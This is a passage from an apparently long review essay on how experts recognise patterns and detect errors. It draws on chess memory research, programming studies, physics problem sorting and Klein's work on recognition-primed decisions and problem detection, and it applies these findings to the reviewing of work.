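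It is less certain that a run of 17 pieces is one unit, because a player who moves quickly between several smaller chunks would also leave no two-second gap. One reviewer of the study suggested that placing pieces one at a time could join small chunks together in the data. Gobet and Simon replied that they saw no reason for this to affect masters more than Class A players. But masters may move from one chunk to the next faster. Chase and Simon's master averaged 2.8 seconds between glances, compared with 3.2 and 3.5 for the weaker players. The copying data are also hard to interpret as one chunk per glance, because Gobet and Simon's masters studied a position at length and looked back only two or three times.

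Some of what masters know may be conceptual rather than visual. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes Lane and Chang's argument that strategic concepts account for part of masters' memory advantage. One such concept is the "bad bishop", a bishop hemmed in by pawns on squares of its own colour. Two positions can each contain a bad bishop without sharing any visible arrangement of pieces. A net that tests for particular pieces on particular squares would need a great many branches to recognise every such position.

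### Noticing a change on the board

A good memory for typical positions could hide an error, and memory tests don't measure whether a player notices that something on the board is wrong. When Chase and Simon's master ran out of pieces he remembered well, he tended to put others where they would function well or where they often stand in real games. If one of those pieces had stood on a peculiar square, he would have moved it to a sensible one without noticing. The master, Hans Berliner, describes mistakes that keep a piece's function in a recollection on the chess programming wiki's page *William Chase*. For example, a bishop might be placed on the wrong square but still on its critical diagonal. Remembering a position this way would not help a player find a bishop that someone had moved.

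Experiments on how players look at the board come closer to error detection. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, tested 16 novices, 8 intermediate players and 8 experts. Each trial alternated between two versions of a board with 20 pieces, which differed only in the type of one piece, for example a knight in one and a bishop of the same colour in the other. Each version appeared for one second, separated by a tenth of a second of blank screen, which makes changes hard to see. The display kept alternating until the player found the changing piece and named both versions of it. Half of the conditions used positions from real games, and the other half used those positions with the pieces shuffled among the occupied squares.

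Experts found the change faster in game positions than on shuffled boards, while novices and intermediate players were about equally fast on both. The three groups did not differ reliably on the shuffled boards, so better eyesight or quicker reactions alone don't explain the experts' advantage. Fewer than 1% of answers were wrong, so that advantage was in speed, and it doesn't show how many changes experts would miss under a deadline.

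The researchers also measured visual span, the area from which a player can take in useful information without moving her eyes. A circular window followed her gaze, and every piece outside it was replaced with a grey blob. After each block of eight trials, the researchers enlarged the window if she had been slower than her usual time without one, and shrank it if she had been faster. After twelve adjustments, the window was about as small as it could be without slowing her down. Experts' windows for game positions were far larger than their windows for shuffled ones, and far larger than the other players' windows for either kind of board. The other players' windows did not differ from each other.

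In a second experiment, 40 other players decided whether the black king was in check (under attack by another piece) on a board of three by three squares. Experts took 0.86 seconds on average and made 1.3% errors, compared with 1.21 seconds and 3.7% for novices. Experts answered without moving their eyes from the empty central square on 16% of trials, and novices on fewer than 2%. When experts did move their eyes, they looked between the pieces more often than novices did, as one would expect if they took in the relation between two pieces at once. Experts also needed fewer looks with ordinary chess symbols than with letters such as K and Q, while novices needed about the same number for both, so at least some of the experts' advantage came from familiarity with the symbols.

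Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, applied the same approach to double checks, in which two pieces attack the king at once. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues asked players to choose the best move in whole positions. They found that experts were faster and more accurate than intermediate players and looked at fewer places.

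In all of these tasks, the players were told what to look for. A player in the check task is like a reviewer with one item on her checklist. In the alternating displays, a player sees both the original piece and its replacement, whereas a reviewer normally sees only one version of the work. The player can therefore find the change even if either piece would be reasonable there.

### How a chunk could expose an error

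*Perception in Chess* proposes no mechanism for noticing errors, but a discrimination net suggests one. If a castled white king has a rook next to it and three pawns in front, and a second rook replaces the pawn nearest the edge, the other pieces may still be enough for the net to reach the chunk for a castled king. That chunk matches the corner except on one square, where it has a pawn and the board has a rook. EPAM uses this kind of mismatch to learn new branches, and a player could use it as a sign that something is wrong.

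The leftover piece stands out only if the player can account for most of the others. In the computer study, masters recalled about 23 of 25 pieces after seeing the board for five seconds, and Class A players recalled about 8. A master would therefore have about two pieces left to consider, while a Class A player would have about 17, with the wrong one hidden among pieces she didn't take in. Similarly, the experienced programmer in the cookie example could stop at one strange line because she recognised the rest of the server's reply.

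This can fail in several ways. If the net tests the edge square first, the wrong piece could send it down another branch, and it might never reach the castled-king pattern. The whole corner would then look unfamiliar, without any one piece standing out. With templates, if the wrong piece stands on a square that the template leaves open, it fills the slot like any other piece, so there is no mismatch to notice. Experts should therefore be good at noticing errors in the fixed core of a familiar pattern and worse at noticing them in the parts that normally vary.

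A position can also fail to match a familiar pattern without containing an error. Chase and Simon's master said he was troubled by positions that looked "unreasonable", but all the game positions came from real games between good players. The ones that troubled him were unusual or came from the middle of an exchange. If he had been asked to flag faulty positions, he might have flagged some of these by mistake. Knowing more patterns would reduce this problem, since a player who has a chunk for a rare but sound formation no longer finds it strange.

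The evidence for this mechanism is still indirect. Reingold and colleagues' results fit it, because experts lost their advantage when shuffling destroyed the patterns. But a wider visual span alone would produce the same result, and this is how Reingold and colleagues explain it. A direct test would show players one position at a time, some with a single piece altered and some untouched, and ask whether any piece was out of place. It would compare alterations to the core of a common formation with alterations to its variable parts, measuring each player's sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). If experts had the same d′ for both, that would count against the explanation based on leftover pieces.

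### Does recognition or search make the expert?

According to Holding, chunking theory had the wrong emphasis. He thought strong players excel because they search ahead and evaluate the resulting positions well, using general knowledge rather than a stock of patterns. He called his theory SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) summarises his objections. He argued that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found consist of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that most are too small to say much about a position. He also held that recognition applies only to the position on the board and so can't explain what happens several moves ahead.

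His best evidence came from a 1982 experiment with Reynolds. They showed random positions for a few seconds to players of different strength. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones, but they were better at finding the best move. Skill seemed to help even without familiar patterns to recognise.

Gobet and Simon accepted two of Holding's criticisms, that the original chunks were too small and that the theory didn't explain how players store information quickly in long-term memory. Templates were meant to fix both problems. They rejected the claim that Chase and Simon had ignored search. In the original account, a player imagines a move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and uses them to get ideas for the next move. Familiar patterns may therefore appear a few moves into the search even when the starting position is random, so a memory test on the starting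 position can't show whether players are using pattern recognition. This is a fair answer to Holding and Reynolds, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a test would have to find out what players recognise in the positions they imagine.

The evidence that Gobet and Simon cite partly supports Holding on the amount of search. Stronger players look slightly further ahead on average, but they don't consider more alternatives at each step. Masters also play well in speed chess, when they have little time to calculate. Holding replied that masters quickly identify a goal and search around it, but SEEK doesn't explain how they identify the goal. Recognition could explain this. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) adds that templates might let a player search among types of position as well as individual moves.

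The two theories are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, but they make different predictions about errors. A player can see an undefended queen in the current position. A move that allows checkmate four moves later may leave the board looking normal, and she will notice the danger only if she plays the moves out in her head. She may then recognise that the position she has imagined is bad.

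Recognising a familiar pattern can also stop a player from finding a better move. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, studied problems in which a familiar solution blocks the discovery of a better one. Gobet and Simon cite an experiment by Saariluoma in which players tended to choose a well-known route to checkmate although a shorter, less common one was available. The pattern they recognised was correct and led to a move that worked, so they had little reason to keep looking.

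## When material is scrambled or unusual

Psychology textbooks often report that a chess master's memory advantage vanishes when the pieces are placed at random. An unpublished Dutch study from the 1960s found this first, but Chase and Simon made the claim famous. They showed three players shuffled boards for five seconds each. On average, the master put back 2 pieces correctly, the amateur 2.5 and the beginner 3. Errors are also departures from the normal, so it matters to reviewers how disordered material can be before an expert's knowledge stops helping.

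### A small advantage on random boards

Three players are too few to show that skill gives no advantage. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw shuffled boards with at least 20 pieces for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand tries. Few of the experiments found a significant difference on their own, because the effect is small and none of them had more than 40 players.

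On shuffled boards, players recall roughly one more piece for every 400 points of rating, compared with about five more on positions from real games. A 400-point gap is large enough that the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. More frequent guessing doesn't seem to explain the stronger players' small advantage on shuffled boards, because it should also have led them to put more pieces on wrong squares. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters misplaced an average of 1.0 piece per random board, while two weaker groups misplaced 3.1 and 3.4.

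The advantage extends beyond chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments with scrambled material from games, music, sport, programming and other fields. Experts outperformed novices in 49 of them. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was .41, so expertise accounted for about 17% of the differences in recall. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to .29, or about 8% of the differences.

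The correlation for programming was .36, based on six experiments in which researchers shuffled the lines of a program. Participants studied the lines for between four seconds and ten minutes. A shuffled program is less random than a shuffled chessboard because each line is still ordinary code, and an experienced programmer can recognise the start of a loop wherever it appears. The programming figure is therefore weaker evidence about very small patterns than the chess figure. Sala and Gobet suggest a similar reason for the high correlation in music, .69, where some experiments used only five notes in nine possible places.

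In an often-cited 1981 experiment by McKeithen and colleagues, experts showed a clear advantage on normal programs but none on scrambled ones, which seemed to repeat the original chess result. Gobet and Simon list it among several similar findings from fields other than chess, and leave open whether the advantage on scrambled material was really absent or the samples were too small to detect it.

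### Why the remaining advantage points to small chunks

Some theories attribute chess experts' memory to high-level descriptions, such as "an Italian opening with pressure on the white squares". Others hold that experts take in the whole position at once instead of piecing it together. Shuffling the pieces destroys both the opening and any meaningful whole, so a theory that relies only on such large structures predicts that experts have no advantage in remembering a random board.

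Chunking theory predicts that stronger chess players will recall random boards slightly better than weaker ones. When 25 pieces are placed at random on 64 squares, a few will form familiar groups by chance, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them. Gobet and Simon tested this with a computer program that learned chunks from grandmasters' games. As the program learned more chunks, up to 70,000, its recall of random boards slowly rose to about 23%.

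Accidental patterns probably don't explain all of masters' advantage on random boards. Players sometimes rebuilt groups of six or seven pieces from a random board, but Gobet and Simon found that not all of these groups were familiar from real games. They suggest that players also invent descriptions on the spot, such as "three white pawns on a diagonal". Masters also know the empty board better than novices do. In an experiment by Saariluoma, they were better at saying whether a named square, such as e4, is black or white. Either ability could help a master remember a random board without any stored group of pieces.

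So the small advantage is evidence against purely holistic theories, but it doesn't show that high-level knowledge is unimportant when the material is normal. In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang base their case for strategic concepts on the finding that players who knew more about chess recalled positions better than their experience alone would predict.

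### Mirror images and composite boards

Reflecting a chess position can make it unfamiliar even though every piece still attacks and defends the same pieces. Gobet and Simon showed reflected game positions to 25 players for five seconds each. Swapping the top and bottom of the board, which also exchanges the roles of black and white, made little difference to recall. Swapping left and right reduced recall from 77% to 63% for masters, from 50% to 39% for the next class ("experts"), and from 35% to 28% for Class A players.

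Recall fell by an average of about 10 percentage points when the positions were mirrored. It fell by 11 points in a computer model in which every chunk recorded the exact squares of its pieces. If chunks recorded only the relations between pieces, as Holding suggested, it would not have fallen at all. The players' extra errors were mostly forgotten pieces, not misplaced ones. Masters left out about 2 of the 25 pieces in normal positions and about 6 when left and right were swapped.

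Saariluoma had also separated location from overall sense by dividing boards into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered the transposed quarters even less well than random boards. When he assembled a board from quarters of four different games, each in its usual place, they recalled it about as well as a real position, even though some of these combinations could not legally arise in a game. Recall therefore depended much more on whether familiar parts were in their usual places than on whether they belonged together. If the same holds for documents, a reviewer could easily remember four ordinary sections of a report without noticing that they describe incompatible plans.

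### Patterns or constraints

Vicente and Wang offered a rival explanation in 1998, the constraint attunement hypothesis. A constraint, in their sense, is a regularity in a domain that matters to people's goals there. For chess they described five levels of constraint, from the board and pieces through the rules of movement, tactics and strategy to the purpose of winning. A master who sees that White is preparing an attack on one wing can expect certain pieces on certain columns, so she has fewer possibilities to remember. The more constraints the material follows, the greater her advantage can be, if she attends to them. Completely random material follows none, so it should give her no advantage.

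The hypothesis explains why some kinds of scrambling matter more than others. *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (Simon and Gobet, 2000) describes an experiment by Coughlin and Patel in which physicians and medical students recalled sets of symptoms presented in scrambled order. Physicians did significantly better than students when the order was irrelevant to the case, but not when it was relevant. Scrambling was harmful where it destroyed information the physicians would have used.

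Vicente and Wang also noticed that the usual random chessboards are not completely random. Researchers shuffle the pieces from a real game, so the board still has one king of each colour and a plausible number of queens and pawns. A master might know what set of pieces to expect after twenty moves, so they proposed an experiment that draws both the pieces and their squares at random. They predicted that experts would have no advantage, while chunking theory still predicted a small one.

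Gobet and Waters ran this experiment with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*. One of their boards had three black knights and three white bishops. Stronger players still recalled slightly more, with a correlation of .34 between rating and recall. The rating difference between an average club player and a grandmaster corresponded to about 1.25 more pieces recalled. The researchers found no sign that better visual memory, better mouse skills, greater motivation or more guessing explained the stronger players' advantage.

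The result contradicts Vicente and Wang's prediction, but only narrowly. Grandmasters recalled 14.8% of the pieces and the weakest group 12.0%, while the second-strongest group did best, at 16.3%. Gobet and Waters acknowledge that stronger players may identify the symbols for the pieces faster, which would help on any board.

Defenders of the hypothesis could count the ordinary appearance of the board and pieces as a constraint. Gobet and Waters trace this possibility to Vicente's 2000 reply to his critics, and answer that weak players are just as used to how a chess set looks. Simon and Gobet object that people can redefine constraints in this way after seeing the results. They also argue that the hypothesis leaves out how quickly people store information and how much they can hold, so it can't explain why masters struggle with random boards seen for a few seconds but improve with more time.

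This criticism is fair if the hypothesis is supposed to explain how memory works. But Vicente and Wang meant it to explain which material experts do well with, and on that it mostly agrees with chunking theory, since chunks come from regularities that a player has met many times. The constraint account is useful to someone designing a review task because it prompts them to ask which of the usual regularities remain in the abnormal material.

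### When only part of the material is abnormal

Reviewers usually see work that is mostly normal and partly unusual, and rarely see work that is completely scrambled. Sala and Gobet excluded partly randomised material from their analysis, so their correlations don't apply to this case. Gobet and Waters, however, included boards on which they left two thirds of the pieces where they had stood in a real game and randomised the rest. Grandmasters recalled only 28% of the pieces on these boards, compared with 84% in game positions.

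A computer model with a comparable store of patterns recalled 53%, so the loss of familiar patterns explains only part of the fall. The partly random boards were mixed with completely random ones, and some players said they had concentrated on a single row or corner. When the researchers restricted the model to two rows, its results moved closer to the players'. People who expect disorder may stop looking for familiar patterns, even on a board that still has many of them.

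Experts can remember material that makes no sense as a whole much better if each step leaves something familiar in view. Simon and Gobet discuss another 1973 experiment, in which Chase and Simon dictated sequences of random legal moves. Stronger players remembered these much better than weaker players, which surprised the experimenters. Simon and Gobet point out that the players studied the starting position for 30 seconds and then had five seconds for each move. The board changed only one piece at a time, so most of its familiar patterns stayed in view, and the players had time to store some of what they saw.

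Barfield tested intermediate amounts of disorder in computer code. His participants recalled a program in its normal order, with whole blocks shuffled, or with single lines shuffled. Chunking theory and the constraint account both predict that experts will gain more from shuffled blocks than from shuffled lines, because a block keeps several related lines together. Simon and Gobet therefore treat the experiment as compatible with both.

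### Programs that run but break the conventions

Code can also be unusual and still work. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that expert programmers rely on knowledge of programming plans, which are stock fragments for common jobs such as adding up a list of numbers, and of rules of discourse, which are the conventions programmers expect each other to follow. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect what it holds. A program that stores the smallest number in a variable called "max" breaks this rule but still runs without errors.

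In one of their two studies, Soloway and Ehrlich gave programmers code with a blank to fill in. Some versions followed programming conventions and others broke them. Advanced programmers did much better than novices on the conventional versions, but lost most of this advantage on the unconventional ones. They tended to fill the blank with what normally belongs there, even though the program needed something else. If a variable is called "max", for instance, a programmer who trusts the name will write a comparison that keeps the largest number.

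A reviewer usually sees complete code, so this result doesn't show that experts would overlook the strange name or the comparison next to it. The mismatch between them might even make an expert stop. It is also unclear whether stopping there would count as detecting an error. The program works correctly, so objecting that it gives wrong results would be a false alarm, but objecting that the name will mislead the next programmer would be correct. Researchers would have to settle this before scoring answers in a test of detection.

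Experts can also lose their advantage on ordinary code when the task requires details they tend not to remember. In experiments published in 1984, Adelson found that novices could outperform experts on questions about how a program worked rather than what it did. Experts tended to remember the program's purpose, while novices remembered more of its individual steps. Remembering the purpose is usually more efficient, but a programmer who remembers twenty lines as "sorts the customers by name" may forget the step that leaves out the last customer.

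### Outside one's own speciality

Even normal material can be unfamiliar to an expert. Chess players specialise in particular openings, which lead to different kinds of position. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) compared expert players of similar general strength who specialised in different openings. On positions from their own openings, players remembered pieces and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. They also considered fewer alternatives in these positions than in unfamiliar ones, and looked further ahead.

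A general rating therefore doesn't show much of the variation in a person's skill. Similarly, a programmer who notices a cookie error immediately may be average at reviewing database code, even though her job includes both.

Material that looks familiar can cause more trouble than material that looks unfamiliar. *Inflexibility of experts* measured how strongly a familiar solution to a chess problem blocks a better one. When a familiar solution was present, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, although the strongest players were less affected. Playing outside one's own openings lowered performance by only about one standard deviation, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. A player in an unfamiliar opening at least has a reason to look at more alternatives.

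### How much of the advantage remains

The chess experiments allow a rough ranking of these disruptions. The table shows the stronger players' lead in recall, in percentage points. For boards with a third of the pieces randomised, the figures show the gain in recall for each 100 points on the British rating scale, about the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster. The figure for game positions in that comparison is an estimate from the averages of four skill groups.

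| Change to the board | Comparison | Lead on game positions | Lead on changed boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped (Gobet and Simon) | Masters and Class A players | 43 | 35 |
| A third of the pieces randomised (Gobet and Waters) | Per 100 rating points | about 30 | 11 |
| All pieces shuffled (Gobet and Waters) | Grandmasters and weak club players | 44 | 6 |
| Pieces and squares both random (Gobet and Waters) | Grandmasters and weak club players | 44 | 3 |

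Experts keep most of their lead when the relations between pieces stay intact. They lose about two thirds of it when a third of the pieces are out of order, and further scrambling reduces it only a little more.

The last column does not measure how well experts detect errors. The quarters that Saariluoma swapped were the hardest to remember, but Gobet and Simon note that players could easily notice them, because they put black and white pieces where the other colour normally stands. Difficulty in remembering something may even be a useful sign that it is abnormal. Conversely, players remembered the composite boards well although some of them were impossible. When Gobet and Simon questioned their participants after the mirror-image experiment, they found no indication that anyone had recognised how the positions had changed. They had not asked the players to look for changes, however, so this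 is weak evidence of what an alert player would notice.

*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) came closer to testing detection. Experts and novices watched a simulated industrial plant that heats and moves water. Some runs were normal, some contained one fault, and in others the readings changed in physically meaningless ways. Participants then recalled the final readings and judged which kind of run they had seen. According to Simon and Gobet's summary, experts recalled more than novices in all three conditions, and recall was best for normal runs and worst for meaningless ones. Determining whether experts were also better at detecting the fault requires comparing each group's hit and false-alarm rates.

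The closest evidence from chess is Reingold and colleagues' experiment with alternating boards, in which experts were not reliably faster than less skilled players when the pieces were shuffled. Remembering one or two more pieces is therefore unlikely to help much in finding a fault in thoroughly disordered material.

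## How expectations reveal what is wrong or missing

Chunks and templates explain how an expert recognises what is in front of her. A reviewer also has to notice what is missing, and she often reads material that arrives piece by piece. A schema helps with both because it lets her predict what she hasn't seen. For example, a programmer who recognises from a few lines that a server is about to send three cookies can predict three separate lines in the reply. If the code produces only one, she experiences an expectancy violation, a mismatch between what her schema led her to expect and what she observes.

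Her prediction depends on which schema the code brings to mind. Someone who sees the same code as "joining pieces of text" has no reason to expect three lines and would find a comma between the pieces normal.

### Sorting problems by principle

The best-known evidence that experts and novices classify the same material differently comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper.

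Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and nearly the same piles when they sorted the problems again. But the undergraduates sorted by the objects mentioned in the problems, such as springs or inclined planes, while the doctoral students sorted by the law of physics that would solve them. Seven of the eight undergraduates grouped two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students grouped two problems that didn't look alike, because conservation of energy would solve both. The doctoral students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because the principle is harder to find than the objects.

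In a second study, the researchers used 20 problems that combined the same objects with different principles. One novice sorted them by object. He also labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although both mainly required conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' grouping by principle for all but one problem. A fourth-year student sorted partly by principle and partly by object, making separate piles for force problems involving pulleys, springs and inclined planes.

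These groups are very small. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016) does not run statistics on the original data because eight students are too few. Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three classes of more than a hundred students each, to see how widely expertise varies among beginners (*Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*). The original result is good evidence that the two kinds of sorting exist, but weaker evidence that all novices sort the same way.

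Another study shows how a category leads to expectations. Chi and colleagues had two physicists and two students think aloud while deciding how to approach physics problems. On average, one physicist named a possible principle after reading a fifth of the problem. In one problem, a block falls onto a spring, and she considered conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped. The researchers think her schema for that principle gave her slots to fill, such as a clear state before and after the fall and no energy lost to friction, and that she read the rest of the problem to see whether it filled them.

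One of the students approached the same problem through two formulas he associated with gravity and springs. He set the weight of the block, Mg, equal to the force of the spring, kx, where k is the stiffness of the spring and x its compression. This gives x = Mg/k, which is where the block would finally come to rest. The greatest compression follows from the energy of the fall:

Mg(X + x) = ½kx²

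x = (Mg/k) × [1 + √(1 + 2kX/(Mg))]

The correct answer is at least twice the student's. His answer leaves out the height X, so it implies that a block dropped from a roof would compress the spring no further than one lowered gently onto it. A checker who thinks in terms of energy should notice that the height is missing, but one who thinks of "springs" and "gravity" would find both formulas present and correctly written. This is an inference from how participants solved problems, because the study didn't ask anyone to check solutions.

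Experts and novices may still look at much the same words. When the researchers asked eight people from each group to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the novices circled almost all the words the experts did, but the experts inferred more from them. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981) similarly conclude in *Expertise in Problem Solving* that gaps in knowledge sometimes seem to prevent novices from making inferences they need. So telling a beginner where to look may not help much if she doesn't know what to conclude from what she finds.

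### Recognising a situation and acting on it

Unlike physics students, fire commanders often don't have time to think. In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain how commanders choose a course of action under pressure. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) recounts that the researchers had expected commanders to compare just two options, but the commanders usually considered only one. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco examined 156 decisions from unusual incidents. In more than 80% of these, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it. Less than 12% showed any sign of comparing options side by side.

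The model begins with recognition. *Command decisions* (Tissington, 2004) lists four things that recognition provides: relevant cues, expectancies, plausible goals and typical actions. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with smoke coming from the kitchen window and recognises an ordinary kitchen fire. He watches the colour and amount of smoke, expects it to thin soon after his crew gets water on the fire, wants to keep the fire away from the stairs, and thinks of sending the crew in through the back door.

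He may then run through the action in his mind. If he imagines the crew getting stuck in a narrow passage behind the door, he can change the plan, or drop it and try the next one that occurs to him. This mental simulation is close to what a chess player does when she imagines a move and the resulting position. It is optional, and ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes it as a second loop that experts often add to make sure they have forgotten nothing.

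If the smoke gets thicker after five minutes of water, the commander has to reassess and look for more information, because this might not be a kitchen fire. If the fire is in the cellar, his goals and chosen action are wrong too, since they, like his expectation, came from judging it a kitchen fire. A failed expectation can therefore reveal a much larger mistake than the detail that failed.

The expectancies are the most useful part of the model for a reviewer. If she recognises a change as a password reset, she may expect the reset link to expire and to work only once, and can check the code for both. She can also mentally simulate the code, for example by imagining two people requesting a link at the same moment. But the model describes how people choose actions, and doesn't predict how many faults a reviewer will find. The 80% figure also depends on the commanders' memories, and they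 could easily have left out an option they considered for a second and rejected.

### How people come to suspect a problem

Many signs of trouble are subtle. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first become concerned when the signs are hard to see. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier studies of nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, fire commanders and others, and interviewed five wildland firefighters and three surgeons. They were looking for hypotheses and did not count how often people detected problems in each way.

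The most complete earlier account was Cowan's 1986 model, in which small discrepancies between the actual and the desired state accumulate until they pass a threshold. People then notice them and decide whether they amount to a problem. Cowan did not base the model on observed cases, and Klein and colleagues argue that it skips the hardest part, recognizing that something is a discrepancy.

They illustrate this with an experienced nurse who was training a new one in a neonatal intensive care unit. Near the end of a shift, the experienced nurse walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly looked slightly rounded. She checked the chart and found that its temperature was unstable. A heel prick from several minutes before was still bleeding. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who immediately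 started antibiotics for a suspected infection.

The trainee had also noticed the baby's temperature drop over four readings in a row, but she treated the baby as cold and turned up the heat in the incubator. The experienced nurse became worried at first glance, before she knew about the readings or the heel. When she learned of the readings, she saw them as part of a pattern that meant the baby was ill.

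Klein and colleagues call such an interpretation a frame. A frame can be a story or a schema, and it determines which facts a person treats as relevant. Detecting a problem means starting to doubt the current frame, and in subtle cases people may do this by seeing the situation in a new way. Once the nurse thought of infection, the baby's sleepiness and bleeding heel looked like symptoms. The trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if asked, but she had no other frame in which the difference mattered.

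They also disagree with Cowan's model, in which each small discrepancy brings a person closer to noticing the problem. People can instead explain a discrepancy away, which may make them more committed to their frame. In studies by De Keyser and Woods, operators of nuclear plants and steel mills held on to an assessment that had been reasonable at first, despite new evidence against it. Experts may be especially prone to this because they know more ways to explain an odd fact.

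Explaining away evidence can also be correct. Another nurse in the collection looked after a large newborn that was pale, sweating and shaking. A test strip showed an acceptable blood sugar level, between 45 and 90. She thought the baby looked low on blood sugar, so she repeated the test several times and wondered whether the strips were faulty or she had rinsed one with hot water. A laboratory test then gave a result of 25, which is very low. Much like the operators, she had rejected evidence that contradicted her frame, but she knew how the test could go wrong and asked for a better one.

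The argument against accumulation is less decisive than Klein and colleagues suggest. They write that none of their cases fit Cowan's model, but they also say that several anomalies triggered detection in some incidents, and that this strategy is consistent with his account. A threshold could also explain the nurse's case if an expert gives mottled skin enough weight for one glance to reach it. Signal detection theory, which has its own threshold, is compatible with either view because it doesn't specify where the evidence comes from. The nurse's case does count against the idea that everyone starts with the same discrepancies and merely adds them up.

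Reframing is a circular explanation, because some of the signs that raise suspicion become clear only to someone who already suspects a problem. Klein and colleagues accept this circularity and propose that noticing the signs and reframing the situation may be the same activity. If so, reframing can't explain why the nurse noticed the baby's skin, because it is just another description of her noticing it. The explanation would have to come from her stored knowledge of how infections look.

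A prediction about the order of evidence would be easier to test. If people explain away a series of minor anomalies, conclusive evidence that follows should affect them less than it would have alone. If the anomalies simply accumulate, it should affect them more. An experimenter could plant several small oddities before a serious error in one version of a report, omit them from another, and compare how many readers notice the error.

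Klein and colleagues also emphasise stance, their term for how prepared someone is for trouble. In about half of the neonatal incidents they reviewed, the nurse was alert, which helped her see what early signs meant. Skilled weather forecasters similarly start work by looking for the day's most unsettled weather. A suspicious reviewer may find more errors, but the incidents don't show whether suspicion makes her better at telling errors from sound work (a higher d′) or just readier to object (a lower criterion).

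People who receive a finished assessment may have fewer expectations of their own to compare it with. Klein and colleagues hypothesize that people who are given a computer's appraisal of a situation will detect early trouble more slowly than people who had to work it out themselves. They cite related findings. In Olson and Sarter's simulated flights, pilots had to accept or reject an automated system's recommendations. They often missed conflicts with safe operation because they couldn't anticipate how a recommendation would affect the aircraft's later configuration. An agent's report may create the same difficulty if it opens with a confident summary, because the reviewer is given a frame before forming one.

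### Noticing that something is missing

A missing number is harder to notice than a wrong one because it isn't on the page. Any report also leaves out countless things, almost all of them rightly, so readers can recognize a particular omission as a problem only if they know the item should be there.

Klein and colleagues give an example from the 1991 Gulf War. The commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction, and he prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. If the report had been true, those ships should have detected the missile and warned each other. He kept up his defences but shifted most of his attention to other matters, and there turned out to be no missile.

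How much he could learn from the silence depended on how strongly he expected the messages. Suppose he initially thought the report was as likely to be true as false, and that no other ship would report a missile that didn't exist. If the other ships would have reported a real missile 95% of the time, their silence lowers the chance of a missile from 50% to about 5%. If they would have noticed and reported it only 10% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 47%. A commander who knew nothing about what other ships can detect would have had little reason to draw a conclusion from the silence, even if he noticed it.

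Learning from absence is hard even in very simple tasks, a result psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In experiments by Jenkins and Sainsbury around 1970, pigeons saw two displays that differed by a single mark, and pecking at one of them brought food. The pigeons learned to tell the displays apart when the rewarded one had the mark, but mostly kept pecking at both when it didn't. Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported a similar asymmetry in adult humans in 1980. These learners had no schema at the start, so the experiments suggest how hard it is to discover that an absence matters. They don't measure how well an expert notices one after years of practice.

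A schema makes an omission easier to notice because it has a slot for each thing the expert expects to find. A physicist who expects the height of the fall to appear in the answer can check whether it does. But a schema can also hide an omission, because people tend to fill an empty slot with its usual content. Chase and Simon's chess master put half-remembered pieces where they normally stand, and Soloway and Ehrlich's advanced programmers filled a blank with what usually belongs there. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen many programs close a file after using it may assume that this one does too. To detect the omission, she has to look for the line that closes the file.

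Some expectations carried over from a neighbouring field can mislead. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did it. By asking about particular babies, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical or nursing literature. According to Kahneman and Klein, a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Most people associate infection with fever, for example, but the temperature of the baby in the earlier case kept falling. A nurse who expected a fever could have been reassured by its absence.

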